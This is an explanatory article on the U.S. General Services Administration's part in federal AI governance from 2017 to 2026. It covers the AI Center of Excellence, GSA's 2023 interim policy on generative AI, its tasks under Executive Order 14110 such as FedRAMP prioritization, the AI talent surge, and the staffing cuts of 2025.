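# The General Services Administration and federal AI governance under Biden, from Executive Order 14110 to its aftermath

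## GSA's AI work before October 2023

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the United States federal government. Wakeman noted in *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots* (2026) that centralized buying was the agency's purpose from the start, and traced the idea to the Hoover Commission of 1949. Between October 2023 and January 2025, GSA played a large part in President Joe Biden's attempt to govern how federal agencies use AI. Biden's Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), signed on October 30, 2023, gave GSA tasks to carry out on behalf of other agencies, such as recruiting technologists. A White House memorandum issued in March 2024, M-24-10, set rules for agencies' own AI, which GSA also had to follow. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Much of GSA's AI work predated EO 14110, and some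 of it dated from Trump's first term.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that wrote M-24-10, issues the memoranda that turn presidential policy and new statutes into instructions for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules on federal hiring and pay, so any plan to hire AI specialists involves it. GSA's technology teams belong to Technology Transformation Services (TTS), which helps other agencies build and modernize their software. GSA also runs two fellowships for technologists, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Since August 2026, the acting head of TTS has been the Treasury Department's chief information officer, according to *Treasury's Sam Corcos Takes On 3 GSA Roles* (Edwards, 2026).

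An executive order is a written directive from the president. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue one. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. OMB usually coordinates the drafting. It circulates the text to the agencies concerned, often for three rounds of comments, before government lawyers check it and the president signs. An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order and draws on the president's authority over the agencies and on whatever order or statute directed OMB to write it. The government handles almost all enforcement internally. Trump's 2020 order on AI, for instance, expressly created no right that an outsider could enforce in court.

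Some of GSA's AI work rested on executive orders and some on an act of Congress, so not all of it was equally easy to undo. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders at once but cannot repeal a statute alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* drew this distinction when Trump first took office. OMB can also replace its own memoranda.

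### The AI Center of Excellence

GSA's AI team grew out of a general modernization program. In 2017 GSA launched the "Centers of Excellence", designed by the Trump White House, which are teams that work temporarily inside an agency to help it update its technology. Their first four clients were civilian agencies: the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, OPM and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. On September 25, 2019, GSA announced a fifth, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose job was to speed up the military's adoption of AI (GSA 2019). In the same announcement, GSA said it was planning an AI center of its own.

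The Pentagon's center needed help building up its technology, and GSA wanted experience for the team it hoped to create. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) called the deal "a partnership of convenience". Two weeks later, TTS director Anil Cheriyan said GSA was adding AI to the program's specialties (Federal Times, 2019) and promised a community of practice where government employees could work on problems together.

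After a year the partners issued a press release listing five achievements, much of it concerning procurement and groundwork. GSA (2020) reported more than $40 million in task orders awarded in four months for the Pentagon center's warfighting project, along with new contracting strategies for data preparation and testing. The partners had also established a cloud platform for military AI developers, written procedures for managing data, and helped set up a consortium on AI for disaster response. The release gave no results from AI systems in use. The partnership also produced an "AI Capability Maturity Model", which organizations use to judge how ready they are to build and run AI. A model of the same name became a chapter of the guide that GSA later wrote for all agencies.

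Congress then put the new team into law. The U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), enacted on December 27 as part of a large spending bill, created the AI Center of Excellence (the Center) within GSA to help agencies adopt AI and to make their efforts more coherent and competent. Congress gave it seven duties:

- to bring together people from agencies, industry, universities and nonprofits to discuss developments in AI;
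- to publish information about agencies' AI programs and pilots on a public website;
- to advise GSA's head, OMB and agencies on buying and using AI;
- to help agencies apply federal data policies to AI;
- to consult the agencies that fund AI projects or write AI standards, among them the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy;
- to advise OMB on policy for agencies' use of AI;
- to advise the White House science office on research policy and national investment.

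These duties were all to convene, publish, consult, advise or assist, and the Center could not compel an agency to act. The Act did not specify an amount of funding for it. GSA's head was to staff it, as far as practicable, with existing GSA employees and people on loan from other agencies, and could add outside fellows. The Center's section of the Act was set to expire five years after enactment, on December 27, 2025. GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources* page still listed the Center a few days before that date. By October 2026, the menu of GSA's *SI governance* page listed the community of practice but not the Center.

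The Act's binding requirements applied to OMB, OPM and individual agencies. OMB had 270 days, until late September 2021, to send every agency head a memorandum on buying and using AI, and had to update it every two years for a decade. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish either a plan for complying or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OPM had 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a federal job category for them, and forecast how many such employees each agency would need. In December 2022, Congress was still legislating on what OMB should consider "when developing" the memorandum, which OMB issued as M-24-10 in March 2024, two and a half years late.

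In the meantime, agencies had Executive Order 13960 (EO 13960), which Trump had signed on December 3, 2020, three weeks before the Act. It lists nine principles for civilian agencies' AI, which must be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, monitored, transparent and accountable (Federal Register, 2020). Each agency had to name a responsible official within 30 days and compile a yearly inventory of its AI uses, to be made public as far as practicable. If an agency found a use that conflicted with the principles, it had to plan either to fix it or to retire it. The order also told GSA to open an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows program within 90 days. It did not cover defense and intelligence, research and development, or AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. Biden's program partly continued this approach, with more demanding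 versions of the public inventories, the named official and the AI hiring track.

By October 2023, GSA's AI work for other agencies had two main public products. One was the AI Community of Practice that Cheriyan had promised. GSA set it up in 2020 with the federal chief information officer's office at OMB, and GSA's *About the community* describes its newsletter, events and working groups. The other was the *AI Guide for Government* (2023), whose August 15, 2023 version was 97 printed pages long. GSA wrote it for senior officials who make spending decisions, and it requires no technical background. Its seven chapters cover terminology, how to organize an agency for AI, responsible use, staffing, data and technology, the maturity model, and how to choose and start a project.

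The Guide's advice was cautious and mostly sensible. GSA warned that officials could not simply buy a product that would work everywhere, and that a system trained on human-prepared data could still give biased results. The Guide's description of the technology has held up less well. GSA classed all existing AI as "task-specific, or narrow AI", called artificial general intelligence "not technically possible" at the time, and put its arrival decades or centuries away. Three years later GSA had dropped the term "AI" from most of its own governance page, though it remained in a few menu entries. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, though Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that it left legal definitions unchanged for now. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among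 federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI".

### The interim policy on generative AI

While the Center advised other agencies, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, set the rules for chatbot use by the agency's own staff. On June 9, 2023, he signed a three-page instructional letter, CIO IL-23-01. It was an interim policy for all GSA employees and contractors, valid until June 30, 2024 according to Cooper (2023). The inspector general and the board that hears contract disputes, which are independent by law, had to follow it only where it was consistent with that independence. GSA did not release the letter at the time, but Federal News Network obtained a copy and reported its contents.

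In the letter, GSA warned that an employee who typed government information into a public chatbot would be sending it to a company system that was not authorized to hold it. The company might then train its model on that information, and the model might later reveal it to someone else.

The first rule was therefore that GSA would block public, third-party generative AI tools on its network and on government-issued devices. The letter's examples of the technology included ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Staff could request an exception for research relevant to their role, or for non-sensitive uses where the input was already public or the question was general. To get one, they filled in a form describing the intended use and acknowledged GSA's IT rules of behavior, including the duty not to expose internal data. The letter also barred staff from getting around the block by using a personal phone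 or laptop, unless the device came under GSA's existing bring-your-own-device rules.

The second rule barred everyone, including people who had been through the approval process, from entering nonpublic federal information into a prompt. GSA defined this information broadly to include personal information, confidential business information, financial disclosures and protected information about purchases, as well as ordinary emails, conversations and drafts that were internal to the agency or preceded a decision.

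GSA treated models running on its own equipment differently, since running them there mostly removes the risk of sending data to an outside company. An employee who wanted to run an open model such as Alpaca on a government laptop had to follow the agency's usual standards for approved software. Before GSA itself deployed a model, it had to assess and authorize it, and the model needed specific permission to handle personal information, have privileged access to GSA systems, or send data to systems that GSA had not authorized.

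For programming, staff could put only publicly available code into a public model, and nothing from GSA's private repositories. Another clause allowed a model access to nonpublic code if the model's owner had an explicit policy of never retaining that code or training on it. The two provisions seem somewhat inconsistent. The second was probably meant for coding tools that GSA might obtain under contract, but the letter is not explicit about this.

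Before using AI-generated code or publishable text, approved users had to review it by hand for accuracy, functionality, suitability for its purpose, and intellectual property problems. GSA required the last check because AI companies may have trained their models on material they did not have full rights to use. The review requirement did not cover other output, such as a summary that an employee read and threw away. GSA also prohibited malicious, inappropriate or illegal uses and reminded staff that it monitors internet traffic, including traffic to public chatbots. The information security office had to put the blocks in place and design the approval process.

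Suppose a travel-policy analyst at GSA wants ChatGPT to turn a published notice on hotel reimbursement rates into plain English, but the site does not load on the analyst's work laptop. The analyst submits the form, explains that the input will be a public document, and accepts the rules of behavior. The exceptions were written for requests like this, and the analyst can go ahead once the security office approves it. Before the summary goes on a website, the analyst must check it against the notice and look for copied text.

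Under the letter, a colleague in contracting who also has approved access could not paste three companies' confidential bids into the tool and ask for a comparison of their prices. The bids contain protected purchasing information and confidential business information, which approval to use the tool does not cover. Deleting the companies' names would not help, because the prices would still be nonpublic.

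Shive told the story in a rather different tone at a conference in March 2024, reported in FedScoop's *With generative AI, GSA encouraged its workforce to ‘explore this space’* (2024). He said GSA's technology leaders had at first let staff experiment while watching "every single action" they took on its systems. Some staff tried out new tools, some wrote term papers, and some connected the tools to public data, "which was perfectly fine". When others tried to connect the tools to private internal datasets, Shive said, "we needed to cut everything off". GSA then introduced a "lightweight compliance framework", in which staff ask and GSA approves.

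The two accounts are consistent if they describe successive stages. The ask-and-approve process sounds like the letter's request form, which would mean that the free experimentation came before June 2023 and that problems with it led to the letter. FedScoop's report doesn't date the stages, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If it is correct, employees had already tried to connect private data, as Shive described, when the letter presented leaks only as a possibility. "Encouraged" does not accurately describe the policy once the letter was in force, because the default answer was then no and employees had to make a case for a yes. How restrictive that was in practice depends on how many requests GSA received and turned down, and neither Shive's account nor the letter includes those figures.

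Other agencies were also improvising rules for AI chatbots. In early May 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told staff that it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites as an "interim decision", Federal News Network reported. A few weeks later, the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, let employees use such tools subject to six considerations, including not sharing personal data and not relying on chatbots for decisions. GSA's policy fell between the two. It blocked the tools, as the EPA did, but allowed exceptions for uses that the Administration for Children and Families would have allowed without one.

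Less than five months after Shive signed the letter, Biden issued EO 14110, which discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI. GSA kept its interim policy until a broader directive, 2185.1A, replaced it on June 7, 2024, according to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024). By August 2025, GSA was supplying chatbots to the rest of the government through a free platform named USAi.

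## Executive Order 14110 and the tasks it gave GSA

EO 14110 covered far more than the government's own use of AI. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own AI well, and lead abroad. GAO counted more than 100 requirements for agencies under these headings, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days. The Department of Labor, for example, had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The order could not provide new money, so agencies had to carry it out with money Congress had already given them or later gave them.

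### Instructions for the government's own AI

Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. OMB had 60 days to convene a council of agencies and 150 days to issue the guidance that became M-24-10. It then had to develop a method for agencies to track how ready they were to adopt AI, and a way to ensure their AI contracts followed the guidance. Every year it had to issue instructions for the public inventories of agencies' AI uses. OPM had 180 days to write guidance on generative AI for federal employees, as well as many hiring tasks. None of this applied to AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

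The order discouraged agencies "from imposing broad general bans or blocks" on chatbots. Agencies were to assess the risks of specific services, limit access where those risks justified it, and write guidelines for staff. They were also to give employees secure generative AI tools, with safeguards in place, at least for experiments and for routine tasks unlikely to affect anyone's rights. The order encouraged agencies to train staff in handling federal information and to negotiate suitable terms with vendors.

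The order discouraged bans but did not prohibit them, so an agency that kept one broke no rule. GSA's own letter of June 2023 was fairly close to what Biden was advising against, though it allowed exceptions. At the signing ceremony, GSA's administrator, Robin Carnahan, told a reporter that she had signed up only the day before for the three or four tools she was allowed to use, according to FedScoop's *Executive order gives GSA a lead role*.

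Section 10 also gave GSA, its fellowships and the board of a fund that it helps to run four tasks with deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Technology Modernization Board considers giving AI projects priority for at least a year | November 29, 2023 | Two discussions in November 2023 and a call for proposals in February 2024 |
| GSA's two fellowships, with other programs, plan the rapid recruitment of AI staff | December 14, 2023 | Initial plans and the start of recruitment |
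| GSA issues a framework for putting emerging technologies first in FedRAMP reviews | January 28, 2024 | A draft in January 2024 and the final version on June 27, 2024 |
| GSA makes it easier for agencies to buy AI through government-wide contracts | April 27, 2024 | A buying guide on April 29, 2024 |

### The FedRAMP queue

GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), established in 2011, to check the security of cloud services once for the whole government, so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. Companies mostly sell generative AI as a cloud service, so FedRAMP was an obstacle for those that wanted federal customers.

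FedRAMP authorization was slow. By mid-2024 the program had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years and was averaging under 50 a year (FedRAMP, 2025). More than 75 others had an agency's approval and were waiting for FedRAMP's review, so a place near the front of the queue was valuable.

GSA published a draft of its framework in January 2024 and received more than 200 comments, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*. The final version came out five months after Biden's deadline. Priority only changed a company's place in line for FedRAMP review. Reviewers held its product to the same security standards as any other, and the agencies sponsoring products kept their own priorities.

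The order named chat interfaces, tools for writing and debugging code, and prompt-based image generators as the products to start with. MeriTalk reported that after reading the comments, GSA added a fourth category for the programming interfaces developers use to build those functions into other software. FedRAMP expected to prioritize three services in each category, or 12 in all. Under its draft framework, once three products of the same kind had priority, later applicants with that kind of product would have gone back to the ordinary queue. The final framework let the program raise the limit if agencies wanted more.

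Companies could apply in two windows a year. The first closed on August 31, 2024, and FedRAMP promised decisions by September 30, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*. An applicant first had to show that its product was the right kind of AI. GSA had planned to use performance benchmarks for this. But commenters asked how the benchmarks related to what agencies would do with the tools, and FedRAMP decided that keeping them current would be impractical. It instead asked for a link to the product's "model card", a public description of how the underlying model operates. Reviewers used the card to confirm that the product was what the company advertised, not to judge how well it worked.

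The applicant then had to prove demand by scoring at least three points under FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024). Each current federal customer earned one point, each authorized cloud service that already used the product earned half a point (up to four services), and each prospective customer earned a quarter point (up to eight customers). A company with one agency as a customer, two authorized cloud services using its product and four prospective customers just qualified. If too many companies qualified, those with the most demand went first.

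At least one of the customers had to be current. Without that rule, a company could have reached four points on indirect and prospective demand alone. The rule favored firms that already had government customers. FedRAMP softened it by counting any agency willing to partner with the company on an authorization, and by treating separate bodies within a department, such as the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as separate customers.

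A company with a prioritized service could use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority*. This condition addressed the worry behind GSA's 2023 letter.

### Funding, buying and training

The Technology Modernization Fund lets agencies seek money for technology projects outside the ordinary budget process, which starts a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. GSA and OMB run the fund, and a board evaluates proposals. The order required only that the board "consider" favoring AI projects. GSA officials told GAO that the board had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. In February 2024 the fund's office invited proposals for AI projects, including generative AI, and by June six agencies had submitted them. The board still planned to evaluate those proposals, and GAO did not name any project that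 had received money.

Six is a modest response from a government with 24 major agencies. The fund's application process, which requires extensive documentation, may be part of the reason. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) noted criticism of that process. According to Brookings, the fund started with $250 million, received another $1 billion from the American Rescue Plan, and has supported more than 60 projects of all kinds at 34 agencies.

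Biden had suggested "a resource guide" as one way GSA could help with the buying task. GSA published its *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* two days after the deadline, which had fallen on a Saturday. The guide gives contracting officers, the officials who sign the government's purchases, questions to ask before buying. It also covers how to define the problem an agency wants to solve, protect data and control costs. GSA recommended trying a product in a test environment before committing to a large purchase. Agencies did not have to follow the guide's advice. Laura Stanton, who oversaw GSA's technology buying, called the guide "a start".

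Biden also told every agency head to provide or expand AI training, and to make lawyers, managers and purchasing staff eligible for training money as well as technologists. The AI Center of Excellence ran a training series for government employees. GSA also announced an AI-themed hackathon in 2024, according to *The Fed Mission Success Round Up*, a newsletter from the vendor Makpar. Neither seems to have mattered much inside the agency. When GSA reviewed its AI work near the end of Biden's term, it did not mention either one. It credited the Center with helping staff find uses for AI and with the *AI Guide for Government*, work that mostly predated the order.

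### What GAO audited

In September 2024 GAO published an audit of the order (GAO-24-107332). GAO selected 13 requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. It reviewed agencies' documents, interviewed officials, and rated each requirement as fully, partially or not implemented. It rated all 13 "fully implemented". GSA alone was responsible for two, the FedRAMP framework and the board's discussion of AI funding. It shared a third, the recruitment plans, with OPM and the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team.

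GAO awarded the perfect score after checking only whether each deliverable existed. It gave full marks to a framework that was five months late and to a discussion at two meetings. It did not measure whether agencies got AI tools sooner or whether the funding call paid for anything useful. On FedRAMP, it concluded that GSA "should be better positioned" to prioritize important services. GAO also left most of the order out of its audit, including GSA's buying guide, which was due a month too late to be covered.

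Still, the rating is somewhat informative, because GAO does not routinely give full marks. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that were behind on earlier AI requirements, and by August 2024 the agencies had carried out four. By that standard, agencies responded to EO 14110 unusually quickly.

Carnahan said in the week of the signing that GSA would play a large role in carrying out the order. She pointed to FedRAMP, protecting government data, and the fellowships, which she planned to expand "incrementally". In a press statement, she spoke slightly more modestly of "key roles", according to GSA.

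Her claim holds up for operations but much less well for policy, where OMB wrote the rules. The order named 28 officials to the new White House AI Council besides its chair. They included the head of the Small Business Administration but not GSA's administrator, although the chair could invite others. The director of TTS did get a seat on the task force for hiring. GSA also controlled things that other agencies needed to use AI at all. FedRAMP was probably the most important of these, and a slow review there could delay a chatbot regardless of White House support.

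### After the revocation

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another order requiring officials to review agencies' actions under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy. The revocation ended Biden's instructions, including the requirement that the FedRAMP framework apply for at least two years, until June 2026. It did not affect FedRAMP itself, which has its own statute. Brookings found that Trump's OMB also kept many structures Biden had created or expanded, such as chief AI officers and use case inventories.

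FedRAMP was by then changing for reasons that had little to do with AI. An OMB memorandum of July 2024 had called for more automation, and in March 2025 GSA launched "FedRAMP 20x", which relies on automated checks. According to FedRAMP (2025), a company in the first pilot could get a 12-month authorization at the "Low" security level without an agency sponsor.

A second AI queue opened on August 18, 2025, with narrower criteria than the first. FedRAMP (2025) limited it to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. The supplier had to keep each customer's data separate and be on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. It also needed demand from five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers, and had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first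 on the list. In its announcement of the queue, GSA (2025) credited the council's request and Trump's AI Action Plan but did not mention the 2024 framework, which had the same basic idea.

Progress was slower than planned at first. OpenAI aimed to finish by early November 2025. That month, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the second company in the queue (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). At the end of December, GSA still expected the first three authorizations in January (GSA, 2025, *AI in Action*). Google's product for agencies was certified on January 21, 2026 (FedRAMP, *Gemini for Government*). OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it had reached the more demanding "Moderate" level. In November, Perplexity became the first company to pass the full 20x process at the class closest to Moderate (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP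 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

The general overhaul probably did more than either queue. By the time GSA announced the second queue, FedRAMP had authorized 124 services in fiscal 2025, compared with fewer than 50 in a typical earlier year. These counts don't show whether the checks are as good as before. Dudley (2026) pointed out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that FedRAMP was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, and that the "independent" assessors who verify companies' security claims are paid by those companies.

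GSA's buying work expanded most. Under a strategy called OneGov, it negotiates prices for the government as a single customer. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and Anthropic offered its Claude model to all three branches of government, Fox News reported. Google signed a deal the same month. Dudley compared such offers to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government under Biden, and warned that those had carried costs of their own. In October 2026 GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, (US)AI (Konkel, 2026). The firm is separate from GSA's own platform, USAi.

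In October 2026 GSA also moved from an advisory buying guide to firmer rules, issuing AI terms for new contracts ahead of a formal regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and a possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns*).

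USAi began as GSAi, a platform GSA had built for its own staff, with a chatbot, a programming interface and a console for monitoring safety and comparing models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi to other agencies at no cost, so that they could try models from several companies side by side before buying. David Shive, who had signed the letter blocking chatbots two years earlier, called it "infrastructure for America's AI future". Biden's revoked order had recommended a similar approach, with secure tools for experiments and routine work instead of a ban. By late October 2026 the free period was over and GSA was converting USAi to a paid service, according to Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free* (2026).

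The AI Center of Excellence survived the revocation because its authority came from a statute, but there is no sign that Congress extended its mandate past December 2025, when it was due to expire. GSA's review of its AI work that year, published within days of the expiry, covered FedRAMP 20x and USAi but did not mention the Center.

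## The AI talent surge and AI.gov

Carrying out EO 14110 required AI specialists, but federal agencies had seldom advertised for them. Brookings found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI. The order therefore launched the National AI Talent Surge, a government-wide recruiting campaign.

GSA contributed mainly through its two fellowships. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which began in 2012, places senior technologists in other agencies for a year. The U.S. Digital Corps, which the Biden administration started in 2021, gives early-career technologists two-year fellowships designed to lead to permanent federal jobs.

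### How the recruiting worked

A new AI and Tech Talent Task Force coordinated the campaign, while agencies and fellowship programs did the hiring. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and OMB convened the task force. Its members included TTS, OPM, and the councils that represent agencies' personnel, data, and AI chiefs. Its report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), was due within 180 days and came out on April 26, a day early.

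On December 29, 2023, OPM gave every agency "direct hire authority" for certain AI jobs. Federal personnel staff normally rate and rank candidates before a manager can choose one, and the authority lets agencies skip that step. It covers IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts in the middle and upper grades of the federal pay scale, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). OPM set the authority to last until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner, so the expiry date did not depend on EO 14110 staying in force.

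The same memorandum let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years, without the usual competition, for people working on the order. Trump's revocation of the order presumably removed the basis for new appointments.

About 30% of the AI job announcements in the surge's first months used direct hire authority. The Department of Homeland Security relied on it to recruit an "AI Corps", which was meant to have 50 members and had just over 30 by October 2024.

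OPM also organized "pooled" hiring, in which several agencies share one recruitment. Ten experts from nine agencies met to define the skills a data scientist needs and how to test for them. OPM then posted a single announcement in January 2024. Candidates who passed the assessment went onto a shared list, and other agencies with similar vacancies could hire those who consented without starting a new search. In February OPM reminded agencies of the incentives they could already offer, such as recruitment bonuses and student loan repayment.

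AI.gov/apply was the talent surge's public page for people looking for federal AI jobs. OMB officials told GAO that the White House's U.S. Digital Service created it with the Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2023. GSA's administrator promoted the page, as Government Executive's *Biden administration plans a multi-agency effort to surge AI recruitment* reported, and GSA's fellowships hired through it. By February 2024, it had directed about 2,300 applications to four programs: the U.S. Digital Service, GSA's two fellowships, and a technology team at the Census Bureau.

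GSA's two fellowships alone received more than 2,500 applications for AI and related jobs in the two weeks after Biden signed the order, more than came through the page to all four programs in about four months. Many applicants must therefore have found the programs some other way.

In July 2025 Trump's White House turned AI.gov into a site promoting its AI Action Plan.

### The hiring figures

The task force broke down its count of hires by hiring route. The count excluded the Defense Department, which had far larger plans to hire more than 2,500 people for AI and related roles by fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal 2025.

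| Route | Hired, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be decided |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be decided |
| U.S. Digital Service | 1 | 7 | To be decided |
| Agencies hiring directly | Over 150 | No figure | Over 500 |

The three special programs had made 22 hires and planned 72 more, which matches the task force's advertised total of 94 by the end of summer. GSA's fellowships accounted for 86 of the 94, with 35 people in AI-specific jobs and 51 in "AI-enabling" jobs. If all went to plan, at least 244 people would have joined civilian agencies by the end of August, about 35% of them through GSA.

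Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* gave the better reading of the 94, as the programs' total since the previous fall. GAO described them as "additional" to the 150 people agencies had already hired, which was true in that they came through different programs. But 22 of the 94 had already started or at least been counted as hires, so only 72 were still to come.

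The hiring numbers are less reliable than they look in the table. Agencies reported their own direct hires, and GAO took the figure from OMB. The "AI and AI-enabling" category was also very broad, covering data scientists and software engineers but also sociologists, civil rights lawyers, program managers and recruiters. There is a good case for hiring all of these people, since an agency that wants to check an algorithm for discrimination needs lawyers as well as programmers. But with a category this broad, agencies could easily have relabeled ordinary hires as AI hires.

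For example, the task force expected GSA to bring in 34 new Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2024 and counted them all as AI or AI-enabling. The 34 apparently included the entire regular class of 21, which GSA had announced in March as supporting "technology modernization goals" at 14 agencies. In the same announcement, *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*, GSA said a second class, on AI, was coming soon. That class was the first to work exclusively on AI, according to *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*. GSA would probably have hired most of the first 21 without EO 14110.

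The growth in applications is weak evidence about staffing. The U.S. Digital Service reported a 2,325% rise in AI applicants but had made one AI hire by the end of March. It had 507 applicants with AI or related expertise, so if the percentage refers to them, the number rose from about 21. The surge did show that plenty of technologists were willing to work for the government, which many people had doubted, but there were too few jobs for them. Agencies said they needed over 350 more people than the 500 they planned to hire.

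New staff also needed tools and computing resources. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and more than half either had no generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. About half lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI, and about half reported no clear way to request these resources. The percentages are rough because the survey averaged only four or five respondents per agency, and the task force described them only as "a subset of the Federal workforce". The results are consistent with agencies' own policies at the time, including GSA's.

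The task force asked Congress for several measures that would have helped GSA, including removing the legal cap on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, a GSA account. The cap limited how far the fellowships could grow. It applied to money from host agencies as well as money from Congress, so an agency willing to pay for more fellows could not necessarily get them. The task force also wanted to make the Digital Corps permanent. Biden's budget for fiscal 2025 requested $2 million to expand the two fellowships and $5 million for GSA to train federal employees in AI. It requested $20 million for AI and technology staff at the U.S. Digital Service, which was supplying 8 of the 94 hires. Host agencies' contributions may partly explain why the request for the fellowships was so much smaller.

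By July 26, 2024, the surge had brought in more than 200 people, according to White House figures in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. The last official total of Biden's term appears to be in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), which reported over 250 "AI practitioners" on October 30. The April plan had implied roughly that many by the end of August. Either hiring for the 500 positions planned for the following year had barely begun, or the new hires had not yet been counted. The fact sheet is also somewhat suspect, because it said agencies had completed every action on schedule when GSA's FedRAMP framework had been five months late.

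In January 2025 GSA took credit for "leading the AI Hiring Surge" and recruiting "record numbers" of AI staff, without giving a number. It had supplied most of the people hired through the special programs, but agencies hired more people directly than through all those programs combined. OPM wrote the rules for direct hiring, and the White House ran the task force.

### The cuts of 2025

New federal employees have weaker protection against dismissal during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years at some agencies. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) pointed out that many people hired after Biden's order were still on probation in February 2025, when the Trump administration began mass firings.

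That month GSA dismissed recent hires across TTS. Two employees told reporters that they saw no pattern in the dismissals, but that the cuts affected a significant number of people in both fellowships, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025).

On March 1, GSA closed 18F, a TTS team of in-house consultants who built software for other agencies. Thomas Shedd, the former Tesla engineer running TTS, told staff at 1:01 on a Saturday morning that GSA had identified the team as "non-critical". Accounting Today's *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office* quoted Shedd as writing that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA. The surge had not hired through 18F, so the closure removed technical staff in general more than surge recruits. The surge had hired through the U.S. Digital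 Service, which became the "U.S. DOGE Service". That office laid off 40 employees, and 21 resigned in protest, according to Biometric Update.

Courts slowed some of the job cuts. In March 2025, a judge temporarily ordered several agencies to take back fired probationary employees, and GSA staff received reinstatement notices, Government Executive (2025) reported. GSA canceled at least one former employee's dismissal but immediately put that person on leave as part of the layoffs, according to FedScoop. Shedd had also told staff that TTS would shrink by half. After another court order, GSA withdrew layoff notices it had sent to two TTS units, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

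The administration defended the cuts on grounds of efficiency. Davis Ingle, a White House spokesperson, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump had "a clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud, and abuse". Shedd said that TTS was keeping its most important projects, including FedRAMP and Login.gov. The closure of 18F, at least, also had a political motive. Elon Musk, who led the Department of Government Efficiency, had called the team "far left" and announced weeks before the closure that it "has been deleted".

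Critics replied that the government was pushing out people it had just worked hard to recruit and would soon want again. On April 3, 2025, Trump's OMB told agencies to look for staff who had built and deployed AI. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* cites former officials who said the new administration had quickly forced out most of the surge's recruits. Angelica Quirarte, who said she had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that 10% were still in government. The White House did not respond to Bennett's request for comment.

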